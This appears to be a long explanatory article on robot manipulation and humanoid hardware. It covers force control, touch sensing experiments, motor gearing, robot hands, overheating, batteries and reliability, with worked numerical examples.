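The position error is the distance from the arm's tip to the target, and the velocity is how fast the tip is moving towards it. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a robot writing on a whiteboard. Kuindersma, the former Boston Dynamics roboticist, explained there that the spring should be soft towards the board and stiffer along its surface.

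Suppose the programmer sets the target 1 cm behind the board's surface, with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre in that direction. The board stops the pen 1 cm short of the target. Once at rest, the pen presses with 100 × 0.01, or 1 newton. If the board is 5 mm closer than the robot's software estimated, the force rises to 1.5 newtons, which is still gentle. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the same error would add 50 newtons and probably crush the tip.

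The pen has to follow the shapes of the letters as it moves along the board. A friction force of 0.5 newtons would pull it 5 mm off course at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, but only 0.25 mm at 2,000. The damping term reduces the push when the pen moves quickly towards the board, which helps prevent bouncing.

The method doesn't always need a touch sensor, because some motors can also measure force. But someone has to choose the stiffness in each direction and decide where the target should be. Kuindersma said that this requires knowing a lot about the robot, its surroundings and the task. An engineer can work this out for a factory arm that does one job for years, but not for every object in a kitchen.

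### Why policies trained on positions lack force information

Learned policies avoid much of this work by copying examples, but most examples record only images and positions. Two recordings may show a hand holding the same rigid mug with its fingers in the same place, even though the hand squeezes with 2 newtons in one and 20 in the other. A policy trained only on the fingers' positions can't learn from these recordings how hard to grip.

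Recordings can contain some force information indirectly. ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed system, records the positions of the arms that the operator moves by hand, instead of those of the arms that follow. If the operator closes the hand-moved gripper further than the mug lets the following gripper close, the gap between the two positions acts like the position error in the spring equation, and the following gripper squeezes harder. But an operator who can't feel the mug has to judge by eye how hard to squeeze.

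Moving slowly partly makes up for missing touch and force sensing. Suppose an arm hits a table unexpectedly, the table pushes back with 2 newtons for every millimetre the arm travels further, and the robot takes 50 ms to respond. At half a metre per second, the arm travels another 25 mm and the force reaches 50 newtons. At 5 cm per second, it travels another 2.5 mm and the force reaches 5 newtons. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compared this to moving a chair with a car, where a driver who goes slowly enough can control the chair's position without thinking about force. But moving slowly doesn't help a robot tell whether its grip is firm enough, and it makes the robot less productive.

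Robots with position-only policies can still do many household tasks that looked out of reach a few years ago. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that DeepMind's vision-language-action models basically learn to move between poses, and that her team had been surprised by "how far you can push it, without any other sensing". But she thought that even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably not be enough. Kuindersma agreed that many useful tasks don't need explicit force control, but said that a generally useful humanoid would.

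Agrawal wants to build policies around force from the start. "No one says to apply a position, right?" he says in *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal* (Woods, 2025). His group trains policies in simulators, which can calculate the force of every contact as well as the position of every finger. But contact is hard to model accurately, which limits this approach too.

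### The same robot with and without touch

Several experiments have tested what touch adds. In January 2026, Ye, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University published *Visual-tactile pretraining and online multitask learning for humanlike manipulation dexterity* in *Science Robotics*. Their robot hand succeeded in 85% of attempts across five tasks and 25 objects. The tasks were turning a bottle cap, turning a tap, sliding a lever, reorienting objects on a table, and reorienting objects in the hand.

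The hand had one ordinary webcam and 20 touch sensors, which together cost about $250. Each sensor reported only whether it was touching something. A network first learned how sight and touch go together from recordings of people wearing touch-sensing gloves. The researchers then used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a separate policy for each task, and had a single policy learn from all of them. When the single policy got into an unfamiliar situation, the policy trained for that task supplied the right movement to copy.

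*Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the study, gives the results of removing one sense at a time. After training, the policy with both sight and touch succeeded on the training objects more than 80% of the time. Policies with only one of the two levelled off below 70%, and their performance fell much more between simulation and the real hand. Without training on these tasks, the full policy sharpened a pencil in 9 of 10 attempts, slid a sleeve on a snack packet in 8 and unfastened a screw in 6. All three tasks need finger movements similar to those it had practised.

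These results support Brooks's view that touch matters, but they count against his suggestion that robots need far richer sensing than anyone has built, because twenty yes-or-no signals are a tiny fraction of what a human hand provides. Finer sensing may matter more for other tasks, such as lighting a match. The *Survey of learning-based approaches for robotic in-hand manipulation* describes a comparison in which touch helped robots learn, but whether simple or detailed signals worked best depended on the task.

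*FTP-1* (2026) also compares two policies trained on the same robot recordings and for equally long, one with touch and one without. On a set of simulated tasks, the policy with touch succeeded 66.7% of the time and the other 57.0%. Touch helped less with lifting a bottle or a can. Without those two tasks, the success rates were 59.5% with touch and 44.0% without it.

Touch also helps outside simulation. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) reports 600 real-world trials of a robot hand with fine touch sensors over most of its surface. The hand did better with touch than without it, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than 1 in 10,000. That figure shows that touch helped but doesn't measure how much.

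### Sensors, recordings or methods

Adding touch sensors to a robot often achieves little by itself. In *FTP-1*, a touch-equipped policy scored about 20 points lower when it was trained only on the tasks themselves, without a large collection of touch recordings. That put it below the policy that had no touch but had trained on the same large collection of movements. In these tests, training on more recordings helped more than adding touch did.

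Other studies show how much the benefit of touch sensing depends on the training method. In *VTDexManip* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study from Zhejiang University, simple touch signals raised success by about 20%, and pretraining a network on sight and touch together added about another 20%. *Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Representation Learning with Action Chunking Transformers for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that such pretraining made the same touch readings more useful, though even the best method's average completion rate was only 54%.

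Touch data is growing but remains scarce. *Touch in the Wild* (2025) describes a dataset of 2.6 million pairs of images and touch readings, recorded with a portable gripper in 12 indoor and outdoor places. That is more than twice the number of photographs used in the ImageNet contest, but the readings come from only about 2,700 demonstrations of 43 tasks. Each demonstration supplies nearly a thousand readings on average, and many of these must be almost identical.

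Better equipment can help with this shortage. Agrawal's group has built a device that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the forces on the robot's joints, while sensors in the robot hand record the contact. Simplifying the signal helps too. Ye and colleagues reduced it to touch or no touch, so their policy worked with several types of sensor and their simulator didn't have to reproduce the exact response of each one, but the policy can't distinguish a light grip from a crushing one by touch alone.

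Brooks suspects that current methods also learn the wrong thing. He thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas most policies react directly to each sensation. If so, a robot would have to learn both the plan and how touch should change it. This idea is plausible but untested, and the Zhejiang results show that a direct policy can do quite well on short tasks.

*Integration and Manufacturing Outlook*, another chapter of the online survey, ranks the problems that touch researchers report most often. The mismatch between simulated and real touch is the most common, followed by failure on unfamiliar objects, then sensor durability and scarce data, which are about equally common. Only durability is plainly a hardware problem, although a better sensor might also be easier to simulate.

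For tasks done in plain view, inadequate recordings and methods now seem to limit robots more than the lack of a suitable sensor does. Cheap sensors already improve results, and most of their potential remains unused. The lack of a suitable sensor matters more when the camera can't see what the hand is doing. Walker's example is finding a key in a pocket, where the fingers have to search for the key, recognise it and turn it round by feel. No amount of training would let a robot do that reliably with only cameras and joint positions.

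## Motors, gears and hands

To find a key in a pocket, a robot hand needs touch sensors and fingers that are slim, strong, quick and able to bump into things without breaking. These demands conflict, mainly because of the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Engineers have largely resolved the conflict in legs, so walking robots are a good test of how much a better body matters. Hands are harder because they have so little room inside.

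### What gears do to a joint

Electric motors work best when they spin fast with little torque, or twisting force, while joints need to turn slowly with a lot of it. Gears between the motor and the joint reduce the speed and increase the torque. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint's torque is N times the motor's, ignoring friction.

Gears also make the joint harder to push. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, has an inertia J, which measures how strongly it resists changes in speed. The inertia that someone pushing on the joint would feel is much larger:

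1. To accelerate the joint at a rate α, the rotor must accelerate at Nα.
2. This takes a torque of J × Nα at the motor.
3. The gears multiply torque by N, so the torque needed at the joint is N × JNα, or N²Jα.

The rotor therefore feels N² times as heavy as it is. Holding a load has the opposite problem. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. If an engineer keeps the same motor and changes only the gears, the effects are as follows:

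| | 100:1 gears | 10:1 gears |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor inertia felt at the joint | 10,000 J | 100 J |
| Motor torque needed to hold an 80 N·m load | 0.8 N·m | 8 N·m |
| Heat while holding it | 1 unit | 100 units |

*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a child-sized research robot that shows how much rotor inertia matters. The motor that swings its leg at the hip has a rotor inertia of 0.000094 kg·m². With 100:1 gears, this would make the 40 cm leg as hard to swing as if the 16 kg robot had an extra 5.9 kg at the foot. With 10:1 gears, close to the robot's actual ratio of 9:1, the extra weight would be 59 grams.

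### Quasi-direct drive

Engineers call this combination of a large motor and low gearing, usually 10:1 or less, quasi-direct drive. It helps a robot survive impacts. When a foot hits the ground, the impact turns the joint, which has to spin up the rotor through the gears. With 100:1 gearing, the rotor strongly resists this motion and the gear teeth take the strain. With low gearing, the leg gives way a little, which reduces the force.

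Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AthenaZero*, measured how gearing affects a robot arm in a collision. They swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrist of their own low-geared robot and into that of a Franka FR3, a popular research arm with gear ratios of 80:1 or more. Their arm responded as if it weighed 0.83 kg, with a peak force of 124 newtons, and the Franka as if it weighed 3.3 kg, with a peak force of 208 newtons. The pendulum bounced back off the Franka but pushed the other arm aside and kept going. Some of the difference came from the Franka carrying more of its motors' weight along the arm.

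Low gearing also lets the motor act as a force sensor, because its current shows how hard it is pushing. Friction hides small forces, and gears multiply the motor's friction along with its torque. For example, motor friction of 0.02 N·m could hide a contact force of 0.5 newtons at the end of a 40 cm arm with 10:1 gears, or 5 newtons with 100:1 gears. High-ratio gearboxes usually add more friction of their own. Neither AthenaZero nor the Berkeley robot has force sensors in its joints.

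Software can partly imitate a light arm by measuring the force on each joint and moving the arm out of the way. But Morgan and colleagues point out that this reduces the motor's apparent inertia by a factor of only about four to six, and can't start until the sensor has detected the contact. The first moments of a collision therefore depend on the arm's real inertia.

The N² rule can overstate the benefit of low gearing. For motors of the same mass m, torque is roughly proportional to m × r, where r is the rotor's radius, and inertia to m × r². A wider motor therefore needs less gearing, but its rotor has more inertia. For a required joint torque T, the inertia felt at the joint is proportional to T²/m, whatever the radius. In theory, then, only a heavier motor reduces that inertia. In practice, as Morgan and colleagues note, gears add mass, inertia and friction, so using fewer of them still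 helps.

AthenaZero also shows the drawbacks of low gearing. Its hand was about 3 mm from the commanded position with no load and 12 mm away with a 1.8 kg load, which is too inaccurate for many factory jobs. The robot can't hold more than 2 kg at full stretch for long without overheating. High gearing is better for a welding robot that repeats the same path all day.

### Falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

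Twenty-three teams competed in California in June 2015 in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest organised by the US military's research agency. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car. The robots had to carry their own power supplies and communicate with their operators over an unreliable link. People watched videos of robots falling over far more than anything else from the contest.

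Competitors from one team collected other teams' own accounts of what had gone wrong. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast to control. Most of the causes they describe had little to do with motors:

- All of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.
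- Three teams had software bugs that they had missed in extensive testing. One of these bugs helped cause a fall on the stairs.
- One robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it stepped off the rough terrain.

Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but by the end they thought it was the operators. Hardware still made every mistake more serious. Their robot was an Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid from Boston Dynamics, and some part of it failed every few hours or days. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. No two-legged robot that fell got up again. At the rehearsal, where safety ropes weren't allowed, the team skipped most of the tasks because it thought a fall would wreck the machine, so it lost the chance to practice them there.

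### Learning to walk in simulation

By then Sangbae Kim's group at MIT was already building robots that could withstand harder impacts. *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, by Wensing, Wang and colleagues, describes the design of the group's four-legged Cheetah robots, which used low-geared motors to control the force at each foot and soften impacts. "Proprioceptive" refers to a body's sense of its own position and effort, which these motors provide through their current. The idea spread quickly. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) lists four of the most agile four-legged robots, from three countries, and notes that all use quasi-direct drive, as this low-geared design is known.

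Around the same time, researchers stopped writing walking programs by hand and began to train policies by reinforcement learning in simulators, where thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once. The simulator rewards each copy for moving as instructed and staying upright. It also varies details such as friction and weight so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values. The researchers then copy the finished policy to a real robot.

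This works only if the simulated robot behaves like the real one. Low gearing helps with that too, because it reduces friction and backlash (the looseness between gear teeth), which are hard to simulate. Liao and colleagues designed the Berkeley robot to be easier to simulate. They left out springs, which are slow to simulate, and mounted most of the motors directly at the joints. Their simulator could then run more than 90,000 steps a second on one graphics chip, and a fairly simple policy was enough for the real robot to hop on one leg and walk up a steep, unpaved trail.

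The robot could also withstand failed experiments. Liao and colleagues recorded 38 falls, which caused only two minor failures. If repairs had taken three days after every fall, they would have added up to nearly four months.

### The 100-metre sprint

The best 100-metre time at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). At the second Games, in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, and then 8.64 in the final, all faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the 2025 best as just over 12 seconds, but Understanding AI reports more than 20 seconds, which supports the slower time.

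Between the two Games, the robot's makers lightened its torso and waist and improved its motors, range of movement and control software, one of their managers told Reuters, as Rediff's *Tiangong Ultra* (2026) reports. Tiangong Ultra took more than 50 steps to Bolt's 41, and a South Korean robotics professor thought this gait reflected what its motors do best. The robotics commentator Scott Walter credited "mostly mechanical optimization" in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. Nobody has published a test of the new software on the old body, so it is unknown how much the hardware and software changes each contributed.

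The three races in 2026 come closer to a test of software alone. According to NDTV's *After Outrunning Usain Bolt, China's Robot Champion Races Towards Real-World Work*, Tiangong Ultra used a different running program in each, all trained in simulation, and its time fell by 8% in four days. But the lead developer, Jack Guo, estimated that by the second race the team had cut about half a second from the robot's response to the starting signal. That could account for nearly all of the improvement from 9.39 to 8.86 seconds. The engineers also repaired robots and brought in spares between races, so the body may not have stayed quite the same.

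Sprinting at this speed still breaks robots. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo said of the earlier development. Tiangong Ultra also cannot stop properly. The 75 kg robot can exceed 17 metres per second. Even if its feet gripped the track with a force equal to its weight, it would need about 15 metres to stop from that speed, and the short run-off area ended in a padded wall. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reports that in the 8.86-second race it fell after hitting the barrier, with sparks flying from its waist.

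### Was hardware the enabler?

Kim told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning had solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, but that "the hardware was the enabler". If he means that learning needed a body that could survive its mistakes, the Berkeley robot's 38 falls support him. If he means that it needed low-geared motors in particular, there are counterexamples. Agile robots have combined old and new hardware with old and new software in every possible way:

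| | Hand-designed control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|
| Low-geared electric motors | MIT's Cheetah 2 jumped hurdles while running (2015) | The Berkeley robot hopped on one leg (2024) |
| Other actuators | The hydraulic Atlas did a backflip (2017) | Cassie ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds (2022) |

Cassie, a pair of robot legs from Agility Robotics, has higher gearing and uses springs in its legs to absorb shocks. Its run shows that a learned policy can control such a body, and the Atlas backflip shows that a robot can be acrobatic without low gearing or a learned policy.

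The new motors had a clearer effect on price. Liao and colleagues list Cassie at $250,000, Unitree's low-geared G1 humanoid at $16,000 and their own robot, without arms, at about $10,000 in parts. According to Papp's *Low(er)-Cost Humanoid Robot Leverages DIY Actuators* (2026), a simpler version with 3D-printed gearboxes costs under $5,000. Many more laboratories could therefore buy a robot and risk letting it fall. That made research on learning more productive, and better control policies in turn gave people a reason to buy the robots.

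There is no single answer to whether hardware or software mattered more for walking, because the benefit of each depended on the other. By 2020 tough robots were cheap and the bottleneck had moved from the body to the software, so better training made an immediate difference. For sprinting robots, hardware seems to be part of the bottleneck again, since their legs and waists break and they can't slow themselves down. For useful work, the bottleneck is reliability. Agility's Jonathan Hurst answered "Not reliably" when Quanta Magazine asked him whether the company's humanoid, Digit, could manage any staircase or doorway.

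### Why arms and hands are different

A robot that walks well won't necessarily handle objects well. When a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything", as the chief executive of one robot company told Understanding AI. A mug, however, can slide, tip or break. Morgan and colleagues point out that a walking robot is light compared with the ground, so its own movements largely determine what happens when a foot lands. An arm is usually much heavier than whatever it touches, so a small mistake can knock the object away before the arm has time to react.

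The AthenaZero paper argues that manipulation algorithms have improved rapidly while robot arms have lagged, and that most researchers still use commercial designs that are decades old. AthenaZero is a robot meant to close that gap. It threw a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second, hit 27 of 33 pitches with a bat, and caught baseballs at up to 18.3 metres per second. Cameras around the room tracked the ball, so the robot didn't have to find it with onboard cameras.

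At the highest speeds, the ball often bounced off the palm before the fingers could close. Morgan and colleagues blamed this on the arm's control software, which couldn't absorb the impact well enough at that speed. The hardware also limited the hand, because friction in the long cables that drove the fingers weakened the grip. The cables ran from motors in the torso, where the builders had put them to keep the arm light.

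### Fitting motors into a hand

The low-geared motors that work in legs don't fit in hands. The smallest actuator in the Berkeley robot's legs is about 5 cm wide and weighs 251 grams. Twenty of them would weigh 5 kg, while a human hand weighs less than half a kilogram. Shrinking the motors would weaken them, because a motor half as long and half as wide has an eighth of the volume and at most about an eighth of the torque.

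Suppose a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle has to push with 20 newtons. The knuckle needs a torque of 1.6 N·m. If the largest motor that fits produces 0.016 N·m, it needs 100:1 gears, which multiply the rotor's inertia by 10,000 under the N² rule. Even a tiny rotor, with an inertia of 10⁻⁷ kg·m², would make the fingertip feel 156 grams heavier than it is. High gearing is a bad fit for fingers because they constantly bump into things. Heavier fingers also need stronger motors in the wrist, elbow and shoulder.

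Some companies accept the gears and keep the motors in the fingers. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, a survey from May 2026, names China's Wuji and Singapore's Sharpa as the leaders in this approach. Both companies make up for the gearing with software that moves a finger out of the way when something pushes it, but the software can't soften the first moment of contact.

Others put the motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with tendons, as in the human body. This leaves room for larger motors and keeps the fingers slim, but a tendon rubs wherever it bends. If it bends through a total angle θ (in radians) and the coefficient of friction is μ, the tension that reaches the finger is

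T(finger) = T(motor) × e^(−μθ)

With a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, the finger receives 73% of the motor's pull. Friction also makes the force reading less certain. If the motor pulls with a steady 10 newtons, the tension at the finger could be anything from 7.3 newtons, when the motor is closing the finger, to 13.7 newtons, when something is forcing it open.

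Writing for Agility Robotics, Hurst still expects tendons to become the dominant design for robot hands. He predicts that highly geared motors in the forearm will drive the hand, with springs in series to absorb shocks and help measure force. He says that tendons wear out and will become replaceable parts, like the soles of shoes.

### Hands on the market

The best-known research hand is Shadow Robot's Dexterous Hand. Twenty motors in its forearm pull tendons that move 24 joints, and the hand and forearm together weigh about 4 kg. Newer hands are lighter, cheaper or both. The figures below come from *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, except those for the 1X hand. The last three hands are open-source designs, so their prices don't include the labor of building them.

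| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpa Wave | 22 powered | often over $50,000 |
| 1X NEO | 25 | part of a complete robot |
| LinkerBot O6 | 6 powered | about $1,500 |
| LEAP v2 Advanced | 22 | $3,000 |
| RUKA | 15, of which 6 powered | under $1,300 |
| CRAFT | 20, of which 15 powered | about $600 |

Sources count a hand's degrees of freedom differently. Nakamura (2026) compares the tendon-driven NEO hand's 25 with 27 for a human hand, while the survey gives the human hand about 21. The count of 21 usually includes four for each finger and five for the thumb, and adding six for the movement of the wrist gives 27. Makers also differ over whether to count joints that have no motor of their own. Lebanon 24's *أيدي روبوتية تنجز مهام البشر بدقة عالية* gives LinkerBot's O6 hand 11 degrees of freedom, probably because its six motors move 11 joints.

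More joints don't make a hand stronger or tougher. Lebanon 24 reports that LinkerBot's hands can grip with up to 50 kg of force, which would match a strong person. Some of the most durable hands on sale, from Psyonic and BrainCo, began as prosthetics and have only six powered degrees of freedom. Tacta makes an unusually specific claim of 30 million cycles for the mechanical parts of its hand, but lifetimes are hard to compare because a cycle of light gripping wears a hand much less than a cycle of hammering.

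The survey concludes that the best robot hands now roughly match human hands in dexterity and sensing, but still fall short in strength, robustness and ease of manufacture. Its author expects good hands to cost a few thousand dollars within five years. Production is growing fast enough to make this plausible. According to Inc. Russia, LinkerBot makes almost 5,000 hands a month and plans to double that.

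Nathan Lepora, who studies robot touch at the University of Bristol, says in HuffPost's *China quiere resolver uno de los principales problemas de la robótica* that the problem of building such hands is being solved, but controlling them remains difficult. Pan Yunzhe, Wuji's founder, similarly says that controlling a hand is much more complex than walking. His company also sells a glove that records how people's hands move and what they touch, so he would benefit if a shortage of such data were the problem.

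### The Rubik's cube hand

A 2019 experiment shows both difficulties. OpenAI trained a single Shadow hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. Turning them without dropping the cube was harder, and the hand learned to do it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, over about 13,000 years of simulated practice. As the policy improved, the simulator made the task harder by varying the cube's size, the friction and many other details.

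The real hand made ten attempts with the researchers' best policy. It completed 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% at the hardest scrambles, which need 26. Sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. In simulation, the researchers locked a randomly chosen joint partway through, as if it had broken. The policy slowed down, then partly recovered as it adapted.

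The hand sometimes solved the hardest scrambles, so its joints and motors could do the task. Better control might have made it reliable, but so might better touch sensing or a sturdier hand. If every turn is equally likely to succeed, a 20% success rate over 26 turns means that each turn succeeds 94% of the time. Reaching 90% overall would require 99.6% per turn.

Hands need to be tough for the same reason legs do. In 2024 Shadow introduced a three-fingered hand, developed with Google DeepMind, that can withstand the repeated impacts of trial-and-error learning. If cheap, sturdy hardware helps with hands as it did with legs, learning may improve them quickly. But the simulator would have to model contact with objects, which is harder than modelling contact with the ground.

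A robot that only has to solve a Rubik's Cube doesn't need a human-like hand. In 2018 two people at MIT built a machine that solved one in 0.38 seconds, using a motor for each face.

### When two fingers are enough

Most robot arms end in a cheap, strong gripper that is easy to control because its two fingers only open and close, a single degree of freedom. Two Sharpa hands cost about $100,000, at least five times as much as the entire ALOHA system, including its arms. Grippers controlled by learned models can fold laundry and do many other household tasks. According to Understanding AI, a pair of grippers can do the work in a large share of humanoid deployments, which involve moving fairly rigid objects, turning packages over, packing boxes or folding clothes.

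That list partly reflects what robots can already do, because companies don't deploy robots on tasks that need better hands, and people don't publish videos of grippers failing at tasks such as using scissors. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* names several jobs that need more fingers, including turning an object over in one hand, holding long or thin objects firmly and using tools made for people.

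A hand that wraps round a hammer's handle can hold it level with less force than a gripper that pinches it. Suppose the hammer's head weighs half a kilogram and is 25 cm from the gripper. Its weight twists the handle with a torque of about 1.2 N·m. Two soft round pads, each 2 cm across and pressing with 50 newtons, can resist only about 0.5 N·m if the coefficient of friction is 0.8, so the hammer swings down. A hand that wraps round the handle can push on it at two points 8 cm apart, and needs only about 15 newtons at each.

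Engineers can often avoid the problem by fitting the hammer head directly to the arm, shaping the gripper's pads to fit the handle, or using a second arm to hold or turn the object. A factory that drives the same kind of nail all day would do one of these. The case for a human-like hand is strongest where a robot must use many different tools that people also use, or equipment that would be expensive to replace. Ingenia's *Hands as machines* gives the examples of staff spreading samples across Petri dishes in sterile drug laboratories and analysing radioactive material in nuclear laboratories.

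Even there, the best hand may not have five fingers. Hurst compares today's copies of the human hand to early aircraft with flapping wings, built before people understood how flight worked. Three strong fingers may be enough for a kitchen robot to use a hammer, a door handle and a mug, though scissors would still be awkward.

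## Heat, batteries, wear and cost

A robot can complete a two-minute demonstration with hot motors, a nearly flat battery and a loose cable. An eight-hour shift is a harder test of its hardware, and a customer will also want to know what each hour of work costs.

### Motors that overheat

In *TWIST*, Ze, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Simon Fraser University had a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, copy a person's movements. They report that most failures came from unreliable hardware. The motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks that required crouching, so the team had to let the robot cool between tests.

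Unitree has since improved the G1. In July 2026, Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI, said that a year or two earlier the robot could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to rest for 30 minutes to an hour. He said operators could now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. By his figures, the share of time the robot can work has risen from at most 14% to between 33% and 60%.

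A motor under a steady load warms up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Its final temperature is roughly

T = T(room) + R × P

where P is the heat it produces in watts and R is the number of degrees by which each watt warms it. Most of P is proportional to the square of the torque. If a motor would settle at 130 °C in a 30 °C room, cutting its torque by 30% would halve the heat and bring it down to about 80 °C. Crouching is hard on a robot because bent knees need a lot of torque to hold the body up, while straight legs carry most of the weight through their structure. Low gearing, which helps legs survive impacts, adds to the heat.

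The problem may be worst in cheap robots. Understanding AI notes that Unitree's low prices probably mean lower-quality parts, but also that its humanoids' faults are better known than those of other makes because researchers buy so many of them. More expensive designs can do better. *RAIPAL* (2026) describes a pair of humanoid arms that each moved a 5 kg disc for 25 minutes without a break, through the worst poses for each joint. The arms can sustain most of the range of loads that human arms can. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 used liquid to cool its leg motors, which adds weight and cost and uses extra power.

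Running strains an ordinary commercial humanoid much sooner. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), the robot's built-in heat protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. The team fitted metal plates to carry heat out of the leg motors and wrote software that slowed the robot when its motor electronics passed 120 °C. The software slowed the robot in only one of the three races that followed.

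### Walking with less heat

Better software can reduce the heat itself. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) studies the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Reinforcement learning handles heat poorly because motors warm up over tens of minutes, while training evaluates actions over a few seconds. An extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees.

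The researchers therefore built a model that predicts each motor's final temperature from the torques and speeds of the current gait. During training, they penalised the policy for the highest predicted temperatures. The policy learned to walk with straighter legs without receiving any temperature readings.

Carrying a 5 kg load, the robot overheated after 19 minutes under an ordinary learned policy. Under the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, even though the room was 4 °C warmer. It also drew 142 watts instead of 244. At 244 watts, the same charge would have lasted about 100 minutes even if the motors had stayed cool.

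The ordinary policy was a weak baseline, however. Unitree's own software kept an unloaded Go2 walking for about two hours before it overheated. In simulations with the 5 kg load, the ordinary policy's hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C. Penalising high torque more strongly, without any model of heat, reduced this to 80 °C, most of the way to the 72 °C achieved by the new method.

Two other studies of four-legged robots found similar effects. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a robot carrying a 3 kg load overheated after 7 minutes with one policy and walked for more than 26 minutes with another. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026), a robot with wheels on its legs overheated after 34 minutes with the manufacturer's software, while its temperature levelled off at around 60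 °C with a learned policy.

Much of the overheating in these robots was therefore a software problem. Walking with straight legs might also keep the G1 cooler, but it has to bend them to pick up boxes from the floor, so no gait will help with that task.

### Batteries and charging breaks

The humanoid Figure 03 has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts five hours, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, so the robot draws an average of 460 watts. A computer drawing 130 watts, the maximum for Nvidia's T5000, would use more than a quarter of that power. The G1 runs for about two hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Comparison Tracker (2026)*, so it would need four battery packs for an eight-hour shift, even if its motors could run that long.

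Figure's robot needs 8 × 0.46, or about 3.7 kWh, to work for eight full hours, which is 1.6 times what its battery holds. It charges at 2 kW. If it takes its breaks within the shift, its working time w and charging time c, in hours, must satisfy

w + c = 8 and 0.46w = 2.3 + 2c

This works out to 7.4 hours of work and 34 minutes of charging, if the charger loses no energy. Digit 5, which Agility Robotics announced in 2026, has a different kind of battery. The robot works for 90 minutes and then charges in 9 minutes, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

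| | Figure 03 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Work per charge | 5 hours | 90 minutes |
| Time for a full charge | 69 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Charging during an eight-hour shift | 34 minutes | 36 minutes, in four breaks |
| Most work possible in 24 hours | 19.5 hours | 21.8 hours |

Agility Robotics (2025) announced that an earlier Digit ran for up to four hours. The company has since traded some running time for much faster charging. Digit 4 could work for only two minutes for each minute of charging, or 16 hours a day.

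For a robot that works near a charger, batteries don't seem to be "the hard limit" that Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) calls them. Doubling the capacity of Figure 03's battery without adding weight would eliminate the 34-minute break but raise output per shift by less than 8%. A bigger battery would matter much more on a farm or a building site, where the robot might have to walk a long way to recharge.

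Figure reports that the energy density of its battery packs has risen by 94% over three generations. The first pack was a bulky backpack, while the third is part of the robot's torso structure, and many of its parts do more than one job. These gains will shrink as cells fill most of the pack, and further progress will then depend on better cells.

### Faults that take months to appear

Some of Agility's robots developed a fault after a long time in service. When a robot crouched, one leg failed and it fell over, but the leg worked again once the robot stood up. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short demonstration would not have revealed it.

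The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures. According to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, no humanoid maker has published one, and the most specific substitute is Figure's account of its work at a BMW factory. That account, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, reports that the company's older Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. The forearm, which packs motors, wiring and electronics into a small space, failed most often. Figure aimed to place more than 99% of loads correctly and to need no human help during a shift, but the account does not give the results.

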